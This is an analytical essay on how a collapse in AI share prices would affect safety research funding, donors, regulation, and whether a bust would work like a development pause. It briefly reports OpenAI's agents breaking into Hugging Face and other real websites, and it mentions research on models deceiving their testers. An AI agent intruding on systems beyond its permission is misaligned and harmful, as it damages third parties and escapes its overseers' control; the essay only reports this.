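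Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2023 was equivalent to about 21,000 H100 chips. Two years later, the same amount was just over 1 percent of its total. A promise of a fixed number of chips covers a smaller share as a company grows, but it would protect researchers in a bust, when a promised percentage would give them fewer chips.

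The episode makes it hard to trust developers to keep a voluntary promise during a funding shortage, when they would already be moving chips from research to paying customers.

### Donors who own AI shares

Independent safety research is connected to the stock market less obviously, through donors whose wealth rises and falls with AI shares. In 2024 Todd urged safety organisations to plan for a crash. Nvidia's shares had fallen 60 percent in 2022, and option prices implied roughly a 15 percent chance that they would halve within a year. AI companies also needed hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue within a couple of years to justify their spending on chips. Todd thought investors might sell if AI revenue failed to double in a single year, even while the technology was still improving.

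The donors would then all lose money at the same time. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, still seemed to own Meta shares, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Their other investments, particularly cryptocurrencies, would probably fall too, so their capital might halve. Todd also feared a spiral in which cancelled projects hurt morale, which led to quarrels within the field and then to hostile press coverage. Advocates who had warned about AI might also lose credibility.

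Todd's one consolation was that a crash would probably come when AI progress was slowing and the danger was receding. Some donors practice "mission hedging", deliberately investing in companies whose success would make the problem worse, so that they have the most money when they need it most. But Todd noted that shares could crash without much change in the pace of AI. The hedge would then fail, because donors would have less money to deal with the same danger.

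Some of Todd's readers thought safety donors shouldn't own AI shares at all. One argued that a person waiting to give away a fortune in Anthropic shares has a reason to oppose a halt to AI development. Todd shared the concern but considered selling very costly. He estimated that if AI companies grew from 5 percent of the stock market to more than half, a donor who held only an ordinary index fund would miss over 90 percent of the possible return. Another reader suggested that people who are pessimistic about AI should want investments that rise when AI shares fall, because a crash might give safety researchers extra years and these donors would then have money to fund research during that time.

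### The loss of FTX's money

Safety organisations lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. His charity, the FTX Future Fund, had committed about $160 million in its first seven months, partly to reduce the dangers from AI. Its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some recipients also had to return money. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay FTX about $27 million.

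A fall in AI shares would in most cases hurt charities less than FTX's collapse did. FTX had misused its customers' money, so its creditors could demand past donations back. If a donor's honestly acquired shares lose half their value, the donor can still give away what remains, and charities keep what they have already received.

Open Philanthropy's 2022 cut in planned giving is therefore a closer comparison. Open Philanthropy advised the foundation Good Ventures on its grants. After the foundation's assets fell steeply, Open Philanthropy reduced its planned giving to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. Those charities worked on global health, but a donor could cut planned giving to AI safety for the same reason.

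FTX also owned about 8 percent of Anthropic. Its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024, most of it for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. At Anthropic's valuation when it listed, even 2 percent would have been worth $30 billion. A donor forced to sell in a slump misses any later recovery, which a donor without debts can wait for.

### What the Anthropic listing added

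Anthropic's rise has made far more money available than FTX offered. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the seven founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their wealth was worth $37.8 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put it at $112 billion at the November listing price of $83 a share. The shares would have to fall by two thirds from that price to bring the pledge back to its March value.

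Anthropic has also given 5 percent of its shares, nearly 850 million, to a new Public Benefit Fund. It matches share donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. In the third quarter it recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares employees gave in August alone, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. At about $95 a share, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching gifts could together be worth up to $156 billion, according to a TechCrunch estimate relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The founders' promise may overlap with the employees' pledges, so adding the $112 billion to that total could count some shares twice.

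Nearly all of this wealth is in a single company's shares, whose price has been very unstable. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and were down to $82 before trading began on 24 November, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). By 3 December they had recovered to a record close of $121.04, and they slipped to about $117 overnight, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The table assumes that the founders and the fund keep the same number of shares:

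| Share price | Founders' promise | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| $111.50 (opening price, 19 November) | $150 billion | $95 billion |
| $82 (24 November) | $111 billion | $70 billion |
| $121.04 (record close, 3 December) | $163 billion | $103 billion |
| $24.21 (80 percent below the record) | $33 billion | $21 billion |

Even after an 80 percent fall, the founders' promise and the fund would together be worth about $54 billion. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has directed just over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. A bust would therefore cost safety organisations much of the money they hope for, but it needn't leave them poorer than before the boom.

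That depends on what the donors do. The founders' promises are voluntary and can be withdrawn, as Dagens PS' *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. Much of the money will go to other causes. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and at least one founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children.

A fall over the next few months would be particularly risky because of when employees can sell their shares. They could sell 10 percent on the day of the listing and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results in early 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must schedule their sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most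 of their shares until spring. The brief fall in November therefore cost charities little, but a slump that lasted until spring would reduce the gifts they receive.

### How exposed safety organisations are

Some charities may already be spending in expectation of this money. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argued in December 2025 that a dollar donated before a large increase in giving does more good than one donated after it. That is a good reason for donors to give early, but a charity that spends its reserves because it expects the increase would be in serious trouble if the shares crashed first.

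A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of safety funding to the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected those listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Only Anthropic has listed so far. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, so much of its future giving depends on the value of a company with large losses.

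Coefficient Giving's main donors could keep giving through a long slump. In late 2025 Moskovitz had about $11 billion and the couple's foundation had about $10 billion more, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They gave away just over $600 million in fiscal 2025, about 3 percent of that wealth. If their wealth halved, they could give the same amount each year for another 17 years before it ran out. But in 2022, a fall in their wealth led their advisers to reduce a planned grant.

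Since FTX failed, charities have tried to protect themselves by finding more donors. That helps when one donor goes bankrupt, but much less when all the donors own AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large safety donor, are heavily invested in AI. He asked several people familiar with the field how likely the leading developers were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One quoted an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher. Another commenter wondered whether the loss would matter much, since safety funding might be worth less if AI had stalled. That reasoning holds only if the crash comes with a slowdown, as in Todd's argument for mission hedging.

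### Institutes that test models

Government institutes have small budgets that don't depend directly on share prices. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, began in 2023 with £100 million and later had about £66 million a year (roughly $90 million). Congress first funded its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in fiscal 2024, with up to $10 million. Anthropic's spending on research computing in early 2026 would have used up the British budget in less than three days and the American one in about seven hours.

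Governments could easily maintain these budgets in a recession, but officials looking for savings might also cut them without much public protest. Politics has threatened the American institute more than the economy has. In February 2025, when American share prices were near a record, the Trump administration was reportedly planning to dismiss up to 500 recent recruits at the agency that houses the institute. A bust would endanger the institutes mainly if governments concluded that AI no longer mattered.

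AI safety institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models and for engineers who can explain them. A developer that had dismissed its own safety staff could offer an institute less help, even if the institute's budget stayed the same.

### What the law requires developers to keep

Some safety spending is now compulsory, unlike in 2022. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, with expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026, could be fined up to about $1 billion, far more than it could save by closing a testing team.

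Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, which might be less than one senior researcher's yearly pay. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has its own auditing and reporting requirements.

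These laws set a minimum well below what the leading developers do voluntarily. A company can meet its reporting duties with a few lawyers and testers and still close the team that studies how future models might deceive people. In California it can also weaken its safety plan, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The laws would therefore protect testing and paperwork better than open-ended research.

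### Cheaper researchers

A bust could also make safety researchers cheaper for charities to hire, since AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Suppose a developer pays a researcher $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares each year, and a charity offers $250,000. The researcher would give up $750,000 a year by joining the charity. If the shares lost 80 percent of their value, that pay cut would shrink to $190,000. Government institutes, which can't match private pay either, would benefit in the same way.

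Lower pay would make up for only part of the lost donations. If a donor's giving halved and the cost of employing a researcher fell by a quarter, the donor could support about two thirds as many researchers as before. A donor who had sold AI shares before the crash and kept giving the same amount could support a third more researchers than before.

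## What a bust would do to regulation and to warnings about AI

New AI laws depend on whether legislators believe the technology is dangerous and whether AI companies can block legislation. A bust could change both, so some people who want stricter rules fear one, while others hope to make use of it.

### Why policymakers might stop listening

Leicht argues that most experts on frontier AI earned their reputations by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than others expected. To keep policymakers' attention, they have stressed the most impressive test results and investment figures and played down their doubts. If AI shares collapsed, officials could compare these experts' old memos with the headlines.

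He expects the experts to lose credibility, and AI developers to lose the most because they made the boldest public predictions. Laws aimed at catastrophic risks would lose support too, since the case for them often relies on fast progress. Policies that help the industry would also lose support, because environmentalists, unions and copyright holders would say they had been right to oppose them. Populists could campaign against AI companies while dismissing serious claims about the technology as hype.

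Losing political support could then deepen the bust. AI companies need governments to relax planning rules and buy their products, so investors might sell more shares if officials lost interest. One of Leicht's readers added that progress may become harder for the public to see. Most people would hardly notice if models advanced from tasks that take an expert one day to tasks that take two days, so officials might wrongly think AI had stalled.

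Leicht advises experts who tied their reputations to rapid progress and investment to keep quiet for a while after a crash, because explaining that they had never ruled out a bubble would only remind officials of what they had said. A commenter on *Some supporters of AI Safety may overestimate the imminence of AGI* describes the dilemma behind this advice: linking safety to the imminent arrival of human-level AI could do lasting damage to the field's credibility in a crash, but policymakers are less likely to act strongly against a danger that seems decades away.

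### The case for campaigning after a crash

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* treats a crash as an opportunity to campaign for restrictions on AI. Its author, who was helping organisers plan a protest movement when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, expects that executives short of money would be too distracted to fight restrictions, journalists would turn against companies they had admired, and the public would be angry about the wasted money and the harm done. The author would rather campaign then than wait for an AI disaster, because a disaster might kill many people and the systems capable of causing one might be so useful that the industry would keep its political and financial support.

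The author agrees with Leicht that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, but thinks a campaign to limit AI could succeed without those warnings. Artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists, families targeted by deepfakes and some Christians already object to AI for their own reasons. Lasting limits would require people who could unite these groups, and perhaps civil disobedience. The author thinks the AI safety community lacks the experience for either.

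Some readers doubted that AI companies would be so weak. One argued that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies and make computing cheap, which might leave developers no worse off. Another expected larger companies to buy the developers that failed, and only investors to be outraged. The author replied that the failure of one leading company would spread, because the whole industry depends on promises of future returns. That persuaded the second reader to put the chance of a cascading crash at 25 percent, though they still thought the lost profits were more likely to go to other companies.

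Companies may also keep their political influence in a bust because it costs them so little. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections. The five hyperscalers spend that much on capex about every half hour. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. A bust severe enough to stop the industry's political spending would therefore also hurt the campaign for regulation.

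### Whether a bubble would prove the warnings wrong

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that a bubble would show that large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, were never a route to artificial general intelligence, because their makers would not be in a bubble if LLMs were a quick route to it. After a crash, people would see warnings about such systems as sales talk. The post suggests that safety researchers should point to harm that AI already does, such as manipulating its users, and work more closely with people who study it. It adds that one benefit would be more time to prepare for truly dangerous systems.

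But the post's definition of a bubble undermines its argument. Under that definition, there is a bubble if AI companies can't earn enough to justify their investments, which the post says could happen even if the technology transformed the economy. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion on a model that can do most office work, and within six months a rival releases an equally capable model and sells it at cost. The developer's investors lose their money, but the technology is just as dangerous and more people can use it.

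Commenters disputed the evidence too. One noted that revenue had grown about 3.5-fold at OpenAI and ninefold at Anthropic in a year, and that railways and the internet had also produced bubbles. The post predates the rapid gains of early 2026, which make its claim of slow progress look even weaker.

Policymakers might still draw the same conclusion. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, already urges them to reject predictions of imminent transformation. He criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for repeating warnings about mass unemployment and human extinction, and says the danger to jobs comes from the bubble. Even a crash caused by rising interest rates would make that advice look wise.

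### What Congress did after earlier crashes

Congress has passed major laws after crashes, but those laws dealt with the financial conduct that people blamed for their losses. Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. WorldCom had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment, which made it look profitable. The law required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and created a regulator for auditors. It did not regulate the internet or the fibre networks that companies had overbuilt.

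The Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010, almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It tightened supervision of large banks, restricted their trading for their own profit, and set up an agency to protect borrowers. It also required many derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, to pass through clearing houses that protect each side if the other defaults. Dodd-Frank regulated the products that had failed, but those were financial products.

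After an AI bust, Congress would probably look first at circular deals, hidden debts and misleading revenue figures. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, progressive House Democrats had already drafted a resolution before the midterms that criticises opaque debt and circular financing. It also opposes bailouts and "exceptional regulatory support" for companies facing collapse. The opposition to regulatory support could matter for safety if a struggling developer asked for an exemption from testing rules.

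An AI version of Sarbanes-Oxley might require Dario Amodei to vouch for Anthropic's computing commitments but not for its tests of dangerous abilities. It could still help indirectly by protecting whistleblowers. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report that shareholders are being deceived, which might cover a researcher who revealed that a developer had lied to investors about a safety test. It would do much less for a researcher who reported a danger that the company had never denied.

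Congress would have more reason to regulate AI models themselves if the models had caused the crash. For example, if an AI agent disabled a large bank and the market fell as a result, the public would probably want more than better accounting.

### Regulation after the autumn sell-off

The autumn of 2026 is an early test of the two predictions, although share prices have so far fallen without a bust. Public alarm about AI began before the market fell. In September, a whistleblower's warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence spread widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump's AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026). President Trump dismissed such concerns in public but privately worried that alarm about AI could upset the markets.

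On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. By the following afternoon they had 237 of 435 House seats and, with allied independents, 54 of 100 Senate seats, according to Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*. The Nasdaq-100 index fell 6.4 percent on 5 November. IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026) attributed the fall to fear of regulation, so politics was influencing the market at least as much as the reverse.

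Leading legislators have not started treating the dangers as hype. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Democratic senator John Hickenlooper wants independent evaluations and a new committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped the parties could find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk". In August, Leicht himself said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that both parties would enter 2027 feeling they had to do something about AI.

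This is only weak evidence against his earlier prediction about a crash. Customers still pay for AI, and OpenAI's agents have broken into real websites, so the technology hardly looks like a failure. If demand for AI collapsed, politicians would find it much easier to dismiss warnings about AI.

It is also weak evidence for the campaigners, since no binding federal limit has followed. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least six Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take votes from 13 Republican senators and, on the early count, 53 Republicans in the House. The Democrats also disagree among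 themselves about licensing and liability.

Trump has not softened his position as share prices have fallen. On 19 November he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, while Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* (2026). But from January, Democrats can make executives testify without his signature, and they are unlikely to let Congress override state AI laws.

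The sell-off may have strengthened regulators abroad. In *The AI Sell-Off Gives EU Leverage Over Big Tech*, Bertoldi and Buti argue that American companies now need European customers to earn a return on their investments, so the European Union can resist pressure to loosen its rules.

AI companies disagree about regulation. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First supported won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, many of them in safe seats, and 41 won.

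Amodei opposes a pause but wants developers to slow down. During a boom, sceptics can say that warnings like his advertise the power of a company's products. That would be harder to argue if Anthropic kept asking for costly rules while its shares were falling, though sceptics could still accuse it of trying to keep out smaller rivals.

### Data centres and dangerous models

Voters have been much more successful at restricting data centres than at restricting models. On 3 November, ten states held votes on 41 local data-centre measures, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In all, 77 percent of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), though many of the measures were temporary pauses or limits on size.

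Their reasons had little to do with dangerous models. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, a university poll found that 55 percent of adults opposed data centres in their communities. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), the professor who presented the poll cited concerns about household electricity bills, the power grid and local control.

A common limit was 25 megawatts. At the power capacity per chip that OpenAI had in late 2025, a site that size could run about 23,000 H100s, more than ten times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. A town could therefore enforce its limit strictly and still host the training of a dangerous model. And a law requiring safety tests before release would not lower electricity bills.

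The polls make it hard to tell concern about AI's dangers from concern about data centers. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Someone worried about bioweapons and someone worried about noise from a data center would give the same answer. Two thirds of voters also said AI would do society more harm than good, but that harm could include lost jobs. The best evidence of support for safety laws is an October Reuters-Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the government was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* (2026).

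Some politicians share both concerns. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A bust could separate the two causes. If developers cancelled their data centres for lack of money, many residents would have less reason to keep campaigning, but the models already trained would still be in use.

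### Jobs and savings

A recession could turn governments against regulation, whatever they thought of warnings about AI. Spending on data centres accounted for nearly all American economic growth last winter and spring, according to analyses cited by the Los Angeles Times. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, told the newspaper that a fall in share prices of 30 percent or more was plausible and could easily cause a recession. He also warned that the government's strained finances would limit its response. Loosening rules would then be attractive because it costs the government no money at first.

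Congress has loosened financial regulation during a recession before. In 1982, it let struggling savings and loan associations, which mainly provided mortgages, make riskier kinds of loan. Many of the associations later failed, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* (Sinha, 2025) cites Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, who lists that crisis with the Great Depression and the crisis of 2009 as financial disasters that followed deregulation.

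When jobs are scarce, Congress can loosen even the rules it wrote after a crash. In March 2012, with unemployment above 8 percent, Congress passed the JOBS Act to help young companies raise money. It exempted many newly listed companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements for up to five years.

A recession would probably put more pressure on governments to relax limits on data centres than to relax safety tests for models. A state that lifted a moratorium on data centres could get builders back to work within months, if someone still wanted to pay for them. Scrapping tests for a handful of frontier models would create very few jobs. Developers could still argue that the tests delayed new products and helped China, and a government desperate for investment might well agree.

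## Whether a bust would work like a pause

A bust could delay dangerous AI, as a deliberate pause in development is meant to do. But people who want a pause usually also want it to have a known start and end, limit every rival equally, and include a way to catch cheaters. They want researchers to use the time to make AI safer. A bust would provide very little of this, although it could slow companies and countries that would never agree to a pause.

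### The delay that Anthropic chose

Anthropic announced a small deliberate delay on 30 November 2026. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month and will now wait at least six weeks, until January. It wants the time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Dario Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before letting a new model help with research into making models more capable.

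The delay frees people for safety work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. In a bust, any of these engineers who kept their jobs would probably be cutting costs or preparing a cheaper model for customers.

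Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, so when the delay ends depends partly on results. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the general form of such a promise, in which a developer delays a model that can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, until certain protections are in place. A bust would end when investors wanted to buy AI shares again, whether or not anyone had built those protections.

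Nobody would know the length of a bust in advance, either. A manager who knows they have six weeks can choose projects that fit, but in a bust that might last six months or five years, they couldn't tell whether a three-year research project would finish in time.

Even Anthropic's delay is only partial. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work will continue and recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

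### Limits on rivals

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei said that the top American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead the main Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If so, a six-week delay could erase between an eighth and a quarter of Anthropic's lead over the Chinese companies, and perhaps all of its lead over OpenAI.

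Anthropic argued in June that a real slowdown would require the leading laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check each other (Finance.ua's *Anthropic призвала к глобальной паузе в развитии ИИ*). Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this concern is an objection to America pausing alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

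A bust would limit some AI developers much more than others. OpenAI would have to cut back long before Alphabet, and Chinese developers with profitable parent companies might barely be affected. The companies with the weakest finances would slow down most, whether or not their models were the most dangerous.

But a bust could slow AI development without anyone's consent. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold China back. A shortage of money would slow many American developers even if the president opposed a slowdown, unless the government replaced the money.

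Rivals who wanted to slow down together would need to agree on what to limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

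log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would score 0.69 and have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with different scores. The middle column assumes natural logarithms:

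| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 2.0 | New abilities expected, but OpenAI does not know which |

Outsiders would find such a limit hard to verify. Pachocki acknowledges, in a list quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that the scores come from OpenAI's private code and that developers use different test data. The scores also don't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Like the limit, a bust would still allow such improvements, because a developer that couldn't afford a larger pretraining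 run could still improve its existing model.

OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's 30 November essay proposes shared limits but does not say what the first limit would be, who would verify it or what the penalty for breaking it would be. Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block training.

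Listed companies have to publish what they spend, so during a bust outsiders could see a fall in spending within months. This would be a crude check, because company accounts don't show what the remaining computers are doing. A developer might halve its capital spending and still do a larger training run by cutting its experiments.

### Whether progress would jump afterwards

The main technical objection to a pause is that it could create an overhang. Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years but lets companies keep building chips and data centres. Researchers keep finding new methods in small experiments but are not allowed to try them at full scale. When the ban ends, developers can use all the new hardware and methods in their first training run. Two years of progress might then arrive within a few months, leaving safety researchers and the public little time to adjust.

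The size of the jump depends on how many computers and new methods accumulate during the ban. If training compute would have grown 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, as in the earlier example, two years would have raised effective compute 225-fold (25 × 9). A ban would hold back some of the new methods, because researchers couldn't test them on large models, but the computers alone would allow a 25-fold jump.

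A funding drought works differently because companies order fewer chips and may keep training on the ones they have. If physical computation grew only 1.5 times a year and efficiency kept its pace, effective compute would grow about 20-fold in two years:

| Over two years | Growth in models actually trained | Growth that computers and methods would allow | Possible jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
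| No slowdown | 225-fold | 225-fold | None |
| Ban on large training runs | None | 25-fold to 225-fold | 25-fold to 225-fold |
| Funding drought | About 20-fold | About 20-fold | Small |

After a drought, developers would still be 11-fold behind where they would have been without it. They could not close that gap in one training run, because the computers needed for it wouldn't exist yet. New orders might take 18 months to arrive, and longer if chipmakers had cancelled factories.

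A demand failure could leave a larger overhang, since chips that customers no longer rented might stand idle. If investors returned and a developer doubled its computing power by renting those chips, it would gain about three months of progress at the old pace. Unfinished buildings with grid connections would also speed up later construction. Some methods that researchers had shelved as too expensive to test might work very well.

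### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technical progress, covering 135 entries in one database and 21 case studies in another. An overhang should appear as steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause, then unusually fast progress made possible by better inputs.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry, and did not really resume until 1963. Jet engines had improved greatly in the meantime, and once a driver put one in a car, the record rose quickly for two years. It then stalled again without quite reaching its old trend. Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause was technical, because the next generation needed three design changes at once.

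AI Impacts concludes that after a ban, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace than at a faster one. But few technologies have had a long pause imposed from outside, so the shortage of examples of faster progress after a pause is fairly weak evidence.

Its explanations for the shortage are more useful for thinking about a bust. One, that temporary bans tend to become permanent, doesn't apply, because no law has to be repealed before investors can return. The others apply more strongly to a bust than to a ban. Investors and students lose interest in a field that no longer looks promising, and the students take longer to come back. Chipmakers also improve their products more slowly when their largest customers buy less. Jet engine makers' business hardly depends on whether anyone is building record-breaking cars, but Nvidia's would certainly be affected if AI developers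 stopped buying chips.

A commenter on the copy of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* posted to the forum LessWrong offered the Washington Naval Treaty as a counterexample. The treaty restricted warships from 1922 to 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small one. Counting a small carrier as 0.3 of a large one, the commenter calculated that the carrier fleet grew more than eightfold by 1945.

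The article's author checked this and found signs of an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the other great powers' navies. The tonnage figures were too unreliable to settle the question. Another commenter said the carriers came from the war itself, since the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. If so, the fleet grew because a government suddenly wanted to spend far more. The same could happen with AI after a bust if governments came to see it as a military necessity.

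A third commenter thought overhangs had already occurred in deep learning, because researchers often beat records soon after getting better hardware. But even a large overhang wouldn't necessarily cancel the delay. Similarly, a country that stopped building ships and then rearmed quickly could still have had more ships by 1945 if it had never stopped.

### What the extra time is worth

Extra time helps some kinds of safety work more than others. A company can improve its locks, computer security and emergency plans without a new model, but studying how a more capable model deceives its testers is much harder before that model exists. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, writes in *The Checklist* that his company's safety work depends "in large part" on access to frontier technology.

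Such research may benefit more from slower releases than from a complete halt. If developers released a new generation every 12 months instead of every six, researchers would have twice as long to study each one while it was still the most capable. A complete halt would give them more time with old models, but if capabilities jumped afterwards, they would have very little time with the new ones. In this respect, a bust that only slowed progress might be more useful than a badly designed pause.

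The timing of the delay matters too. Tom Davidson says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that going slowly matters most while the most extreme risks are emerging. The article cites interview-based research estimating that automating AI research could make progress two to 20 times as fast. At those speeds, a six-week delay would hold back as much progress as a delay of 12 to 120 weeks at the previous pace.

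A company can save a pause for the dangerous period, but nobody can choose when a bust happens. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but a funding shortage that began that year might not reduce the supply of new computers until mid-2028. An earlier bust might delay the dangerous period without lengthening it, though a lasting chip shortage would also slow automated researchers.

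AI may already be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports doubts about the finding because Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version and because its spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' abilities. If spending explains the speedup better than help from AI does, a bust would slow Anthropic more than METR's account suggests.

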